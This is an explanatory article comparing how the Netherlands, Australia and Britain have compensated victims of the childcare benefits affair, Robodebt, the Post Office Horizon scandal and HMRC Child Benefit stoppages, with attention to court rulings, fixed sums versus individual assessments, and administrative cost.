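On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, found that decisions on actual loss had completely stalled and that high penalties had not sped them up. It set the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. The Joop opinion article *De Raad van State beschermde de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens* (2026) reports the court's estimate that clearing the open claims would take about 18 years without intervention.

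The penalty probably could not make delay expensive enough to speed up claims. The ministry pays penalties from the redress budget, which it underspent by €1.2 billion in 2025, mainly because claims for further loss took longer than planned. If all 16,000 parents now waiting received the usual maximum of €15,000, the total would be €240 million, a fifth of that underspend. The redress effort lacked staff and workable procedures, and the staff who handled the court cases could not work on claims.

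In July, the lower Midden-Nederland district court refused to follow the ruling. It held that the law does not allow a judge to leave out the penalty, and that parents could not enforce a judgment against the state without one. It gave the ministry 66 weeks beyond the legal limit of 52, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* (2026). The judges added that parents mainly want to know when to expect a decision.

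On 2 December, the Council of State confirmed its position (Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026)). It accepted that a zero penalty is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection, but thought that fining the ministry would do more harm than good. Because the ministry could not say how long claims usually take, the court applied the statutory two-week deadline, which it knows is unrealistic. Parents who win such a case now receive no money when the ministry misses that deadline.

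### Payments to children

The Dutch state also pays the children of recognised parents, who often grew up in poverty because of the debts. The amount depends on the child's age on 1 July 2023. It starts at €2,000 for children under six and rises by €2,000 at each of the ages 6, 12, 15 and 18, so anyone aged 18 or over receives €10,000. Officials can pay these sums without assessing each child's experience, and by the end of 2025 they had paid 115,368 children.

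Age is a rough measure of harm. An older child probably lived with the debts for longer, but a 17-year-old whose parents repaid €3,000 receives the same as one whose family lost its home.

On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague ruled that three children could claim more than the fixed sums they had received. The benefits office had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It also seized most of her wages, and she testified that she lost her home twice. She received €197,092 in compensation, which she says all went on debts. The children received €6,000 or €8,000 each, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*.

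The state argued that it had wronged only the mother. The court agreed that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so breaking them does not by itself make the state liable to the children. But the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires public bodies to consider the interests of any child a decision affects. The court found that the state could have foreseen that years of demands would put the whole family in serious need, and that it had given the children too little attention. The court also treated the children's fixed payments as help, not as compensation for their actual loss, so accepting the payments did not prevent them from suing.

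The court has not yet set an amount and urged the two sides to settle. It also stressed that the case was exceptional, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Whether the ruling applies more widely matters to the budget, since an extra €10,000 for each of the 122,715 recognised children would cost €1.2 billion.

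The Midden-Nederland court rejected a similar claim by two adult children who had received €8,000 and €10,000. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoofdprijs*, which summarises an NRC article, reports that the family had received about €690,000 in total. The judges found that the benefits office had not treated the mother unlawfully, because it had repeatedly written to her for evidence before demanding the money back. The children's lawyer expects to appeal. In both courts a child's claim depended on how the state had treated the parent, and a court can rule against a family on that question even after the scheme has paid them.

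### Robodebt's refunds and two settlements

Australia first returned the money it had collected under Robodebt, the scheme that calculated debts from averaged income. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, recorded that the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,970 each. They did not have to prove loss to get it back, because government records showed who had paid and how much. The government announced the refunds in May 2020, six months after the Federal Court ruled that the method was unlawful.

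It also dropped the debts it had not yet collected and paid A$112 million, including legal costs. That would be less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, which is little more than interest on their money.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about the scheme that the judge did not have in 2021. The claimants' lawyers appealed the first settlement and won a second one, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. The people who led the lawsuits will receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 each for years of inconvenience.

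The second settlement is worth about A$3,800 per claimant if divided equally, nearly twice the average refund. That is still a small sum for anyone whose health broke down under the pressure of a false debt. For the earliest victims, it came eleven years after the scheme began.

SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be debts the government had no right to collect, which Murphy's judgment put at about A$1.76 billion. Adding A$112 million and the second settlement's A$548.5 million, which includes costs, gives A$2.42 billion. Compensation beyond refunds and cancelled debts makes up about a quarter of the total.

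### Fixed sums and assessments for postmasters

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The software recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash should be in the till, but errors in it could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real and held the people who ran the branches liable under their contracts. Many paid from savings or loans.

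The Post Office also prosecuted some sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of these cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and defendants had little access to the records that could have provided that evidence. As with Robodebt, the accused had to disprove a figure that their accuser's software had produced. Some pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

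In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled with 555 claimants for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or about £22,000 each. The government later opened a further compensation scheme for them, alongside schemes for people who had repaid shortfalls and people whose convictions had been overturned.

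Claimants can generally choose a fixed sum or a full assessment. The fixed sum is £75,000 for people who suffered shortfalls and £600,000 for those with overturned convictions. These sums are a form of banding, because the law has already sorted claimants by the worst thing that happened to them. Fixed sums are also much quicker than assessments, according to the National Audit Office's figures for the shortfall scheme.

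By 30 September 2026, the Post Office redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87 percent of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. By then, nearly seven years had passed since the High Court ruling and more than 25 since the first false shortfalls. New claims over convictions must arrive by 31 July 2027. Family members can already register for a separate scheme, but it will not start processing claims until early 2027.

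The choice between a fixed sum and an assessment has also caused disputes. Suppose a postmaster expects about £100,000 from an assessment. Taking a fixed £75,000 would cost him about £25,000 but save him about six months of waiting and the work of documenting losses from twenty years ago. Like Tom in the invented example, he may accept because he needs the money now.

In October 2026 the government announced an independent review, opening in November, for people who accepted a fixed offer in the shortfall scheme and now believe it was too low. Another review covers people who were told they had too little evidence even for the fixed sum. These reviews help people who settled under pressure, but they weaken the main administrative advantage of a fixed sum, which is that it closes the case. Treating the fixed sum as an interim payment would have made at least the first review less necessary.

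### Child Benefit's £3,200

HMRC has paid much less compensation than the others. Its Child Benefit checks stopped payments on the basis of incomplete travel records. By April 2026 it had cleared or found eligible 14,156 people and paid £3,200 in compensation to 51, so about one in 280 received anything beyond their restored benefit.

Most of these families probably lost much less than a Dutch parent or a postmaster, which justifies a smaller payment. For a parent of one child who missed three monthly payments of £117, interest at 8 percent a year would come to only about £5. The larger losses were overdraft fees, late rent and the hours spent finding documents, and these differ too much between families for HMRC to know them without asking.

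The number of people paid is the greater concern. HMRC already has the names and bank details of everyone whose payments it wrongly stopped, and knows how long each family went without them. It could automatically send them all a small fixed sum and invite those with larger losses to claim more.

### Records, running costs and realistic targets

The four efforts paid fastest when the state already had the information it needed. Australia could refund debts using its own records, and Dutch officials could pay children based on their dates of birth. Assessments of further loss took far longer because they depended on information the state did not have.

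The state may also hold records that the victim cannot see. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State held that the Dutch benefits office must disclose more information in lawsuits by parents who suspect it labelled them as guilty of intent or gross negligence (Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026)). The office had refused these parents a payment that depends on the label. Parents can hardly prove what an official entered in a database, so a fair scheme has to make the agency search its own records.

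Assessing people individually is expensive. The Dutch ministry has budgeted about €4.3 billion from 2026 onwards, including about €1.1 billion (25 percent) to run the schemes. If half of that €1.1 billion went on the 16,000 open claims for further loss, each would cost about €34,000 to handle, nearly half the average payment so far. In Australia's second settlement, administration (up to A$60 million) and legal costs (A$13.5 million) make up 13 percent of the total, or less than A$600 per claimant. The Australian method is cheaper partly because it involves a less detailed look at each person's life.

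Auditors on both sides of the North Sea have criticised the planning. In its 2024 review, the Algemene Rekenkamer said the main Dutch assessments were progressing steadily but the handling of further loss was worrying. A year later it asked for clear goals and realistic plans, so that the public and parliament know what to expect. The ministry had by then dropped its target of 14,000 SGH agreements a year, and SGH aimed for 4,650 in 2026. To settle all 16,000 open claims by the end of 2027, all routes combined would need to settle about 1,200 a month, about three times SGH's target rate.

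The National Audit Office found in 2024 that British departments tend to build each compensation scheme from scratch, without a central body or common framework to guide them. That can take years. The Dutch redress organisation had 420 full-time staff in January 2021 and reached 2,320 only in January 2025, five years after it was founded and more than three years after the government had first hoped to finish.
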